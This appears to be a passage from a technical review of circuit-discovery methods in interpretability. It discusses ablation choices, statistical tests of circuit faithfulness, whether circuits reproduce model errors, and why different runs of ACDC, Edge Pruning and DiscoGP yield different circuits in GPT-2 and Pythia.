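Removing the helpful head raises the loss almost twice as much as removing the negative one, although both change the logit difference by the same amount. The model already gives the right name a probability near 1, so a larger logit difference hardly changes the probabilities. In this example, a mask would drop the negative head at any penalty above 0.006 per head. On a prompt where the two names are about equally likely, dropping the same head would raise the loss by 0.12, or 20 times as much. Such prompts are rare in IOI, so they barely affect the average.

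The ACDC results fit this. With KL divergence as the metric and a threshold of 0.0575, the circuit contained neither of the two negative name movers. At 0.00398 it contained both, but it also had 443 edges and included several heads outside the hand-found circuit. With logit difference as the metric, no threshold recovered them. Conmy and colleagues report that SP also tends to miss these heads.

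### The dispute over zero ablation

Yu and colleagues, who developed DiscoGP, argue that a circuit can also get an undeserved score when the removed parts are replaced with anything other than zero, because those parts can still contribute to the task. They therefore think a circuit should be able to do the task with everything else set to zero. As evidence, they measured the cosine similarity between each edge's activations on original and corrupted prompts. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction.

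| Task | Mean activation | Corrupted activation | Activation from an unrelated sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical agreement | 0.878 | 0.907 | 0.582 |
| IOI | 0.943 | 0.996 | 0.597 |
| Facts | 0.951 | 0.960 | 0.556 |

Because the replacements are similar to the originals, Yu and colleagues conclude that "removed" edges may still carry a lot of information about the task. They point to ACDC's IOI circuit, which performs close to chance when it runs alone. Wang and colleagues had avoided zero ablation because its results were noisy, but Yu and colleagues attribute the noise to flaws in the circuits.

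The standard objection to zero ablation, which Conmy and colleagues take from earlier work by Chan and colleagues, is that it pushes the network too far from any state it could normally be in. Yu and colleagues' own measurements give it some support. Activations from unrelated sentences have a similarity of almost 0.6, so a large part of a typical activation is the same whatever the text is about, and zero ablation removes that shared part.

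High similarity also doesn't show that information about the answer gets through. Two vectors of equal length with a similarity of 0.996 differ by about 9% of their length. The corrupted prompt is supposed to differ only in what decides the answer, so that 9% may contain all of the edge's information about which name is right. The rest encodes what the two prompts share, for example that someone is giving something to someone.

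The two sides therefore want circuits to explain different things. With corrupted activations, a circuit has to explain why the model predicts Mary rather than John, but not why it predicts a name. With zeros, the circuit has to produce Mary from the prompt on its own. This would explain why DiscoGP's edge circuit for IOI keeps every MLP and more of the early heads than ACDC's circuit, but drops many of the middle and late heads that ACDC found. Yu and colleagues removed each circuit's heads from the model one layer at a time. In most layers, and especially the early ones, accuracy fell further when they removed DiscoGP's heads. They conclude that previously found circuits had missed essential parts. But nearly everything later in the model depends on the early layers, so removing heads there would probably hurt many tasks, and the result does not show that these heads are specific to IOI.

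Experiments with trained masks and circuits give mixed evidence about replacing activations with zeros. On induction, all of Conmy and colleagues' methods reached a lower loss with zeros than with corrupted activations, on both trained and reset networks. This puzzled them because zeros should do more damage, and they suggest that zeros may disable negative parts more thoroughly. On docstrings, zeros were much worse. At the same threshold, ACDC's circuit had 177 edges and a KL divergence of 3.35 with zeros, compared with 98 edges and 0.67 with corrupted activations. SP's AUC was also lower with zeros on all three tasks with hand-found circuits.

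The results from reset networks are a reason not to judge learned masks only by setting the rest of the network to zero. A circuit that passes this test can do the task, but so can some circuits in networks that never learned it.

### Statistical tests for circuits

An average score leaves out much of how a circuit behaves. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by turning the usual claims about circuits into statistical tests, three of which describe an ideal circuit.

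- **Equivalence.** On a random prompt, the circuit and the model should be about equally likely to get the higher score. The test allows the circuit to win between 40% and 60% of the time.
- **Independence.** With the circuit removed, the rest of the network should have scores that are statistically independent of the full model's scores. If they still rise and fall together, some of the mechanism remains outside the circuit.
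- **Minimality.** Each edge should matter more than edges that are there by chance. To get a comparison, Shi and colleagues added random paths to the circuit and measured the effect of removing one of the new edges. A circuit edge should have a larger effect than 90% of these.

Equivalence would catch an over-optimised circuit, because it would outscore the model on nearly every prompt.

Shi and colleagues applied the tests to six circuits from earlier work. The circuits of two compiled Tracr programs passed all three. A hand-found induction circuit passed independence and minimality, and the docstring circuit passed only minimality. The IOI and greater-than circuits in GPT-2 small failed every test. Removing about 20% of the IOI circuit's edges, or about half of the greater-than circuit's, barely affected faithfulness.

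Passing the equivalence or independence test is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a circuit passes unless the data show a clear violation. A small or noisy dataset therefore makes passing easier. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their tests miss a real difference.

Two other, more lenient tests compare a circuit with random ones. In the first, the IOI and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model. The second checks whether removing the circuit from the model does more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size. All four hand-found circuits passed this test when the random circuit's edges came from outside the circuit being tested, but the docstring circuit failed when they could come from anywhere in the model.

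The result of this second test depends on the type of ablation. On IOI and greater-than, replacing the whole model's activations with corrupted ones did less damage than replacing only the circuit's, which is hard to explain if damage measures how much of the mechanism is gone. The fully corrupted model may have little preference between the answers, while the model with only its circuit corrupted may favour the wrong one. The anomaly disappeared with zero ablation, so corrupted activations are not always the safer choice.

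None of the six circuits came from a learned mask. A mask trained with a size penalty might do well on minimality, because the penalty acts against useless edges, but the other two tests would be more informative.

### Reproducing the model's mistakes

If a circuit shows how a model reaches its answers, it should also give the wrong answer when the model does. Zhang, Geng and colleagues tested this on several tasks, including IOI in GPT-2 small, in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (September 2026). The model preferred the wrong name on 884 of 100,000 test prompts. They ran each circuit on those 884 prompts and on 10,000 that the model got right, and counted how often the circuit chose the same name as the model.

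The Edge Pruning circuits came from three training runs on 13,000 prompts, including 135 that the model got wrong. For both Edge Pruning and EAP-IG, Zhang and colleagues chose the smallest circuit that recovered at least 85% of the model's logit difference on validation prompts, measured relative to an empty circuit. The table shows the percentage of prompts on which the circuit and the model agreed.

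| Circuit | Size | Model right, mean ablation | Model wrong, mean ablation | Model right, corrupted activations | Model wrong, corrupted activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found by hand | 26 heads | 99.5 | 15.2 | 91.2 | 40.6 |
| ACDC | 402 edges | 97.3 | 11.8 | 91.5 | 24.8 |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 edges | 99.1 | 41.7 | 97.8 | 51.4 |
| Edge Pruning | 256 to 268 edges | 98.3 | 11.4 | 93.7 | 17.6 |

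Guessing between the two names would reproduce half of the model's errors. The Edge Pruning circuits reproduce far fewer, so they usually give the right answer where the model gives the wrong one. With corrupted activations, they recover 100% of the model's average logit difference but only 17.6% of its errors. With mean ablation, they recover 149% of the logit difference, so they are also overconfident. Edge Pruning minimises the KL divergence from the model and does not reward right answers as such. But the model was wrong on only 1% of the training prompts, and a circuit can have a low average divergence while reproducing almost none of those errors.

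EAP-IG's circuit reproduces more errors, but it has about 25 times as many edges as the Edge Pruning circuits, so the comparison does not show that attribution scores capture errors better than learned masks do at equal size.

Errors might be hard to reproduce because they are close calls, in which a small disturbance can change the answer. To test this, Zhang and colleagues were able to pair 805 of the 884 errors with correct answers on which the model's preference was equally strong to within 0.1 logits. Under mean ablation, the Edge Pruning circuits agreed with the model on 93.0% of the paired correct answers and 11.1% of the errors, so close calls explain little of the gap on IOI. They explain more on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. A circuit with 2% of the edges in Llama 3.1 8B agreed with the model on 80.0% of all its correct answers there but only 46.7% of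 the paired ones, which is lower than the 54.9% agreement on errors.

Including more errors in the search helped only partly. When errors received half the total weight in ACDC's KL loss on IOI, agreement on errors rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, while agreement on correct answers fell from 98.7% to 91.0%. A search on 500 errors and 500 correct answers gave 44.2% agreement on errors and 91.4% on correct answers. Zhang and colleagues did not report the same experiment for Edge Pruning.

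They then used a greedy search to find what the hand-found circuit was missing. The search selected 63 of 3,574 possible additions, each a head at a particular token position. On 26,000 new prompts, where the model made 225 errors, the extended circuit reproduced 75.1% of the errors, compared with 14.2% for the original circuit. Its agreement with the model on correct answers fell only from 99.3% to 98.9%.

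This search rewarded the reproduction of errors, so it could have built a circuit that makes the model's mistakes through a different mechanism. Two controls make that less likely. Random extensions with a matching structure reproduced between 17% and 41% of the errors. Adding a constant bias towards the wrong name reproduced 20%, with the same loss of correct answers. On a further 5,200 prompts, though, agreement on correct answers fell by 0.85 percentage points, more than the 0.5 points the search allowed.

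Part of the missing mechanism involves a word that should be irrelevant. In "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to", the model answers "Courtney" instead of "Sara". Some of the added heads read the object, here "bone", and affect the heads that normally steer attention away from the repeated name. Zhang and colleagues replaced what these heads read from the object with what they would have read from "snack". This restored the right answer on 107 of the 137 prompts whose errors the extension had recovered. A circuit selected for average performance can leave out this influence and score almost as well, because the object doesn't change the answer on most prompts.

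## Different runs, different circuits

Two mask-training runs on the same model and task can return different circuits that score equally well. A single OR gate can cause this.

### OR gates

Suppose two edges with mask values $x$ and $y$ feed an OR gate with output $\min(1,x+y)$, and the task needs an output of 1, which either edge can supply alone. With a penalty of $\lambda$ per edge, keeping both edges adds $2\lambda$ to the loss, while keeping only one adds $\lambda$. The two single-edge circuits therefore tie for the lowest loss, and which one a learned mask selects depends on its random starting values and noise. ACDC's choice depends on its search order. On Conmy and colleagues' toy OR gate, it removed the first head it reached and kept the other.

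Ties multiply across a network. If a circuit needs one edge from each of $k$ gates, and each gate has $m$ interchangeable inputs, there are $m^k$ equally small circuits. Ten gates with two inputs each give 1,024. Two random choices share $k/m$ edges on average and together cover $2k-k/m$, so their overlap, the shared edges divided by all edges in either circuit, is about

$$\frac{k/m}{2k-k/m}=\frac{1}{2m-1}.$$

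That is a third for two alternatives per edge and a fifth for three.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, distinguish OR gates from AND gates, which need all their inputs, and from adders, whose inputs contribute independently. The usual test corrupts everything outside the circuit and checks that the model still gives the same answer. The smallest circuit that passes contains every input of the AND gates and adders but only one input of each OR gate. Chen and colleagues add the reverse test, which corrupts only the circuit and checks that the model gives the output it would give on the corrupted prompt. An OR gate stays on until all its inputs are corrupted, so a circuit must include all of them to pass.

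To see whether adding the reverse test makes the results more stable, Chen and colleagues extracted 30 circuits from GPT-2 small under different random seeds and counted the edges on which each pair disagreed. For IOI circuits of 1,000 edges, adding the test to Edge Pruning's loss lowered the average disagreement by about 90 edges. The reduction was 22 edges for ACDC and 5 for EAP. Faithfulness stayed about the same, and removing the new circuits from the model did more damage, which suggests they were more complete.

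### Every circuit in a small network

In a very small network, one can list every circuit that works. One example is an invented network for XOR, which should output 1 when exactly one of its inputs $x$ and $y$ is 1. Neurons $A_1$ and $A_2$ both compute $\max(0,x+y)$, neuron $B$ computes $\max(0,x+y-1)$, and the network outputs 1 if $A_1+A_2-4B$ is above 0.5.

Under zero ablation, three node masks give the right answer on all four inputs: all three neurons, $A_1$ with $B$, and $A_2$ with $B$. Edge masks allow more circuits. $B$ needs both its inputs, but $x$ can reach the output through $A_1$, $A_2$ or both, and so can $y$. This gives $3\times3=9$ working circuits, seven of which keep all three neurons. Two node-wise runs can therefore keep the same neurons without determining the connections.

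In one of those seven circuits, $A_1$ reads only $x$ and $A_2$ reads only $y$, so neither neuron computes the sum it computes in the full network. No node mask could produce this circuit. An edge mask can therefore keep the right neurons but change what they compute.

Preferring small circuits doesn't decide between $A_1$ with $B$ and $A_2$ with $B$, because each has six edges. A stricter measure that requires an exact match with the full network's outputs would remove the ambiguity, but it would also rule out any pruning, because only the full network meets that requirement. For example, the full network outputs 0, 2, 2 and 0 on the four inputs, while $A_1$ with $B$ outputs 0, 1, 1 and −2.

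Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) did this kind of enumeration on trained networks in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. In one XOR network with two hidden layers of three neurons, 85 circuits computed XOR perfectly when run alone. On average, they found 536 ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates that were consistent with the neurons' activations. No network had exactly one explanation of this kind, and the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 when they widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, even though they counted only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network.

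Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of valid circuits, up to about four gates. Méloux and colleagues had expected this because a network that performs more tasks has fewer spare parts. Language models perform many tasks but are also far larger, so this result doesn't establish how much ambiguity they contain. A bigger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones still had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. The criterion for these counts was lenient, because a circuit only had to give the right answer, not match the full network's numerical output.

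### Circuits that avoid each other

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* searches for such alternatives in language models, mainly GPT-2 small. Its target is what the researchers call the Functional Anisotropy Hypothesis, the assumption that a single mechanism, or nearly a single one, carries out each ability. They first find a circuit with DiscoGP's edge masks. They then train a new mask with an extra penalty on the edges already found. If $R$ is the set of those edges, $E$ the set of all edges and $\theta_e$ the trainable number behind edge $e$'s mask value, the extra term is

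$$\lambda_o\,\frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e\in R}\sigma(\theta_e).$$

Since $\sigma(\theta_e)$ is the probability of keeping the edge, reusing old edges carries a larger penalty than using new ones. The researchers measure the result by the same overlap as above, which they call intersection over union.

On IOI, one circuit had 1,158 edges and another had 1,289. Both predicted the right name every time, but they shared only 96 edges, an overlap of 4.1%. The table gives the results for several tasks. Its last two columns show the overlap between runs that differed only in their random seed, and the share of nodes in common between the two circuits trained to avoid each other.

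| Task | Accuracy of the two circuits | Edge overlap with penalty | Edge overlap, seeds only | Node overlap with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 100%, 100% | 4.1% | 18.5% | 64.2% |
| Pronoun gender | 96.0%, 95.3% | 6.2% | 21.0% | 62.1% |
| Pronoun number | 98.0%, 91.3% | 5.3% | 21.1% | 61.4% |
| Noun number | 100%, 96.2% | 5.8% | 22.8% | 55.3% |
| Docstrings | 98.9%, 100% | 11.0% | 21.3% | 93.0% |

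The researchers describe the overlaps with the penalty as close to chance. But for IOI, two random sets of these sizes would share about 46 edges, and the real circuits share twice as many even though the penalty discourages overlap. Without the penalty, the overlap is more than ten times what chance would give. The formula for OR gates gives 18.5% if each edge has about three interchangeable alternatives.

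The node overlaps look much more stable mostly because the circuits keep so many nodes. The two IOI circuits use 68% and 73% of the model's nodes, and random sets of those sizes would overlap by about 54%.

The researchers also ran each search 20 times. When only the seed changed, the 20 IOI circuits shared 20 edges and used 6,560 different edges in total. With the overlap penalty, they shared 11 and used 7,382. The researchers take so few shared edges as evidence that there is no common core. But if each run had picked its roughly 990 edges at random, the 20 circuits would have used about 15,000 different edges in total and almost certainly shared none. The circuits therefore vary a lot, but they come from a limited part of the model and all include a few of the same edges.

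### The three-edge circuit

Those few edges led the researchers to an 11-edge core that still got over 90% of IOI prompts right. They then searched its subsets for the smallest one that worked, which has three edges. The first carries the embedding into the first MLP, the second carries that MLP's output into the value input of head 7 in layer 10 (counting from zero), and the third carries the head's output to the logits. Alone, these three edges get 86.7% of prompts right.

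The chain probably works by counting names. Its head, one of the negative name movers in the hand-found IOI circuit, receives nothing through its query and key, so every position has the same key and the head attends equally to all the tokens so far. It would therefore lower the repeated name's logit about twice as much as the other name's, and the correct name would end up with the higher logit. This explanation is inferred from the wiring and has not been tested. If it is correct, the circuit finds the answer differently from the full model, where the head attends selectively.

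*All Circuits Lead to Rome* argues that even these three edges are not indispensable. Removing any one of them from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, while removing any two lowered it to about 31%, well below guessing. That drop is hard to explain if the edges form a chain, because removing one should already have broken it.

The argument also relies on searches that could not use the three edges. On ordinary IOI data, these searches never found a circuit with more than 80% accuracy. The researchers then split the prompts by the order of the names and trained a separate mask for each order. This produced sparse, accurate circuits without the three edges. However, splitting the data makes the task easier. The answer is always the first name in one half and always the second in the other, so a circuit can choose the name by position without detecting which one is repeated. The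 experiment therefore doesn't show that a circuit for the full task can work without the core.

The researchers also give a theoretical reason to expect many circuits. They assume that the contributions of the parts add up, and group circuits by their rounded outputs on all the test prompts. If there are more circuits than possible groups, at least two circuits must fall into the same group and behave almost identically on those prompts. The argument needs a small test set. Their proof counts one part per head and MLP, which gives $2^{156}$ circuits for GPT-2 small. With one number per prompt, rounded to three values, 100 prompts already allow $3^{100}$ groups, which is more than the number of circuits. Two circuits in the same group also need not behave like the full model, so the proof has to assume faithfulness separately.

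They conclude that a discovered circuit is one valid realisation among many, and that the computation behind a task is dense and distributed. They still regard each circuit as causally relevant, so they do not reject circuit discovery.

### Ablation, loss and seeds

The main experiments use zero ablation, which can favor circuits that rely on constants, and the three-edge chain is likely one of them. Two comparisons in the same paper help show how much the results depend on the choice of ablation.

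Shuffling the order in which ACDC visits the heads of a layer changes the circuit it finds. Under corrupted activations, the circuits averaged 353 edges, and of the 608 edges that appeared in any circuit, 174 (29%) appeared in all of them. Under zero ablation at the same threshold, the circuits averaged 2,195 edges, and only 302 of 6,951 (4%) appeared in all of them. Zero ablation therefore made the results much less stable in this experiment.

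Edge Pruning uses corrupted activations, and its results show that the choice of loss matters too. The researchers ran it with several seeds for each of two losses, its usual KL divergence from the full model and a cross-entropy loss on the task's answer, as in DiscoGP.

| Task | Loss | Average edges | Lowest overlap between two runs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | KL divergence | 499 | 34.0% | 97.0% |
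| | Task answer | 320 | 6.4% | 98.7% |
| Docstrings | KL divergence | 3,428 | 34.4% | 88.3% |
| | Task answer | 1,749 | 10.9% | 99.8% |

Low overlap does not require zero ablation. Training with a loss on answers also produced it with corrupted activations and no penalty on reused edges. With a KL loss instead, runs on IOI agreed about five times as well. The researchers suggest that this stability comes from edges that preserve the model's whole output distribution rather than the task. They may be right, but if a circuit is meant to describe what the model does, it is reasonable to expect it to reproduce that distribution. The researchers did not combine the overlap penalty with a KL loss and corrupted activations, because Edge Pruning's size target made the penalty hard to add. It is still unknown how little circuits could overlap under that stricter test.

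Most of the remaining variation seems to come from something other than OR gates. Two Edge Pruning circuits with 499 edges each and a 34% overlap disagree on about 490 edges. At 500 edges, Chen and colleagues' reverse test reduced the average disagreement on IOI by only about 45 edges. The comparison is rough because the set-ups differ and the pair with 34% overlap is the least similar one.

Variation between seeds also affects comparisons between tasks or prompts. Bhaskar and colleagues' two CodeLlama circuits overlap by 35%, but circuits from two GPT-2 runs on identical prompts can overlap just as little.

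### Circuits for different inputs

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) separates these two sources of difference. The researchers used ACDC with corrupted activations and a KL loss on five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The task was to copy a word that had followed the same sequence earlier in the prompt. They drew the words from four frequency bands in the training data, plus a mixed control, and extracted three circuits for each, with fresh prompts each time.

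Circuits from the same word-frequency band overlapped by 79.5% in the smallest model and 38.5% in the largest, compared with 76.3% and 36.6% for circuits from different bands. Word frequency therefore changed the circuits slightly but reliably, and most of the variation also appeared between repeated extractions from one band. Someone who extracted only one circuit each for rare and common words would have seen a large difference and could easily have mistaken it for evidence of two mechanisms.

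To find out whether the differences mattered, Bayat Makou and colleagues added the edges found in only one band to the edges all five conditions shared. The added edges helped the other bands 81% to 97% as much as their own, whereas edges that did something specific to rare words, for example, should help mainly on rare words. Only 1% to 2% of the band-specific edges appeared in all three extractions, compared with 57% to 82% of the fully shared ones. In every model above 70 million parameters, the edges shared by most of the conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

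A negative result like this could mean that the test is too weak to detect real differences. To check this, the researchers trained small transformers to either copy from the prompt or recall a memorised answer, depending on a cue. Direct ablation confirmed that six of these models used different parts for copying and recall, and the same pipeline detected the difference in both structure and function.

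Overly generous scoring also made the differences between circuits easy to miss. Keeping every outgoing edge of each node in a circuit, instead of only the selected edges, raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points, so such a score mostly measures the effect of the added edges.

Models do seem to use different computations for some inputs. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite work by Franco and colleagues (2026), who traced a separate circuit for each IOI prompt and found that the circuits fell into families by sentence template. The same name mover head could carry quite different signals from one template to another. The prompts differed in structure, such as name order, as well as in wording.

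### Redundant mechanisms or a weak criterion

Runs could find different circuits because the model contains several mechanisms that can each do the task, and each run finds a real one. They could also differ because many subgraphs score well on the training objective, even though the model doesn't use them as separate mechanisms.

Some redundancy is real. Wang and colleagues knocked out all the name movers, and the model's performance barely dropped. When Chen and colleagues sorted IOI edges into gates, the inputs to an OR gate nearly always came from heads with the same role in the hand-found circuit, as expected if those heads back each other up.

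*All Circuits Lead to Rome* describes the low-overlap circuits, by contrast, as mechanisms that coexist and are active in normal operation. If that were true of the two IOI circuits, removing the first should leave the second able to do the task, because 1,193 of its 1,289 edges would still be in place. Instead, accuracy fell to 46%. Either both circuits depend on some of the 96 edges they share, and so have a common core, or zeroing as many edges as the first circuit contains breaks the model whichever edges they are. Neither explanation fits two independent mechanisms. A better test would remove only the first circuit's unshared edges and compare the damage with that from removing the same number of random edges outside the second circuit.

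The effect of the loss also suggests that the criterion is weak. If the model had many separate mechanisms that each produced its normal output, requiring circuits to match the whole output distribution should not make them agree so much more. Even circuits found with the KL loss may use the wrong mechanism. Zhang and colleagues found that Edge Pruning circuits reproduce few of the model's errors on IOI. Two circuits that match the model's errors as well as its correct answers would be much stronger evidence of redundancy than two that only reach 100% accuracy. Repeating the overlap-penalised search on a reset network would also help, because if it found many accurate circuits there, their number in the trained network would be weak evidence of what the model had learned.

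The Pythia results suggest that one mechanism can also produce many circuits. The edges that most conditions shared were nearly enough for the task. Adding band-specific edges to the fully shared edges could raise accuracy by 12 to 76 percentage points, but the gain was nearly the same on every band. In that situation, keeping only the edges that most runs select is a reasonable way to find the stable part. Bayat Makou and colleagues report that doing so raised accuracy by about five percentage points. The same method would work poorly on a model with true OR gates. If three inputs are interchangeable and each run keeps one at random, each input appears in about a third of the runs, so a majority vote over many runs would discard all three. With only three runs, the vote would usually keep one of them by chance.
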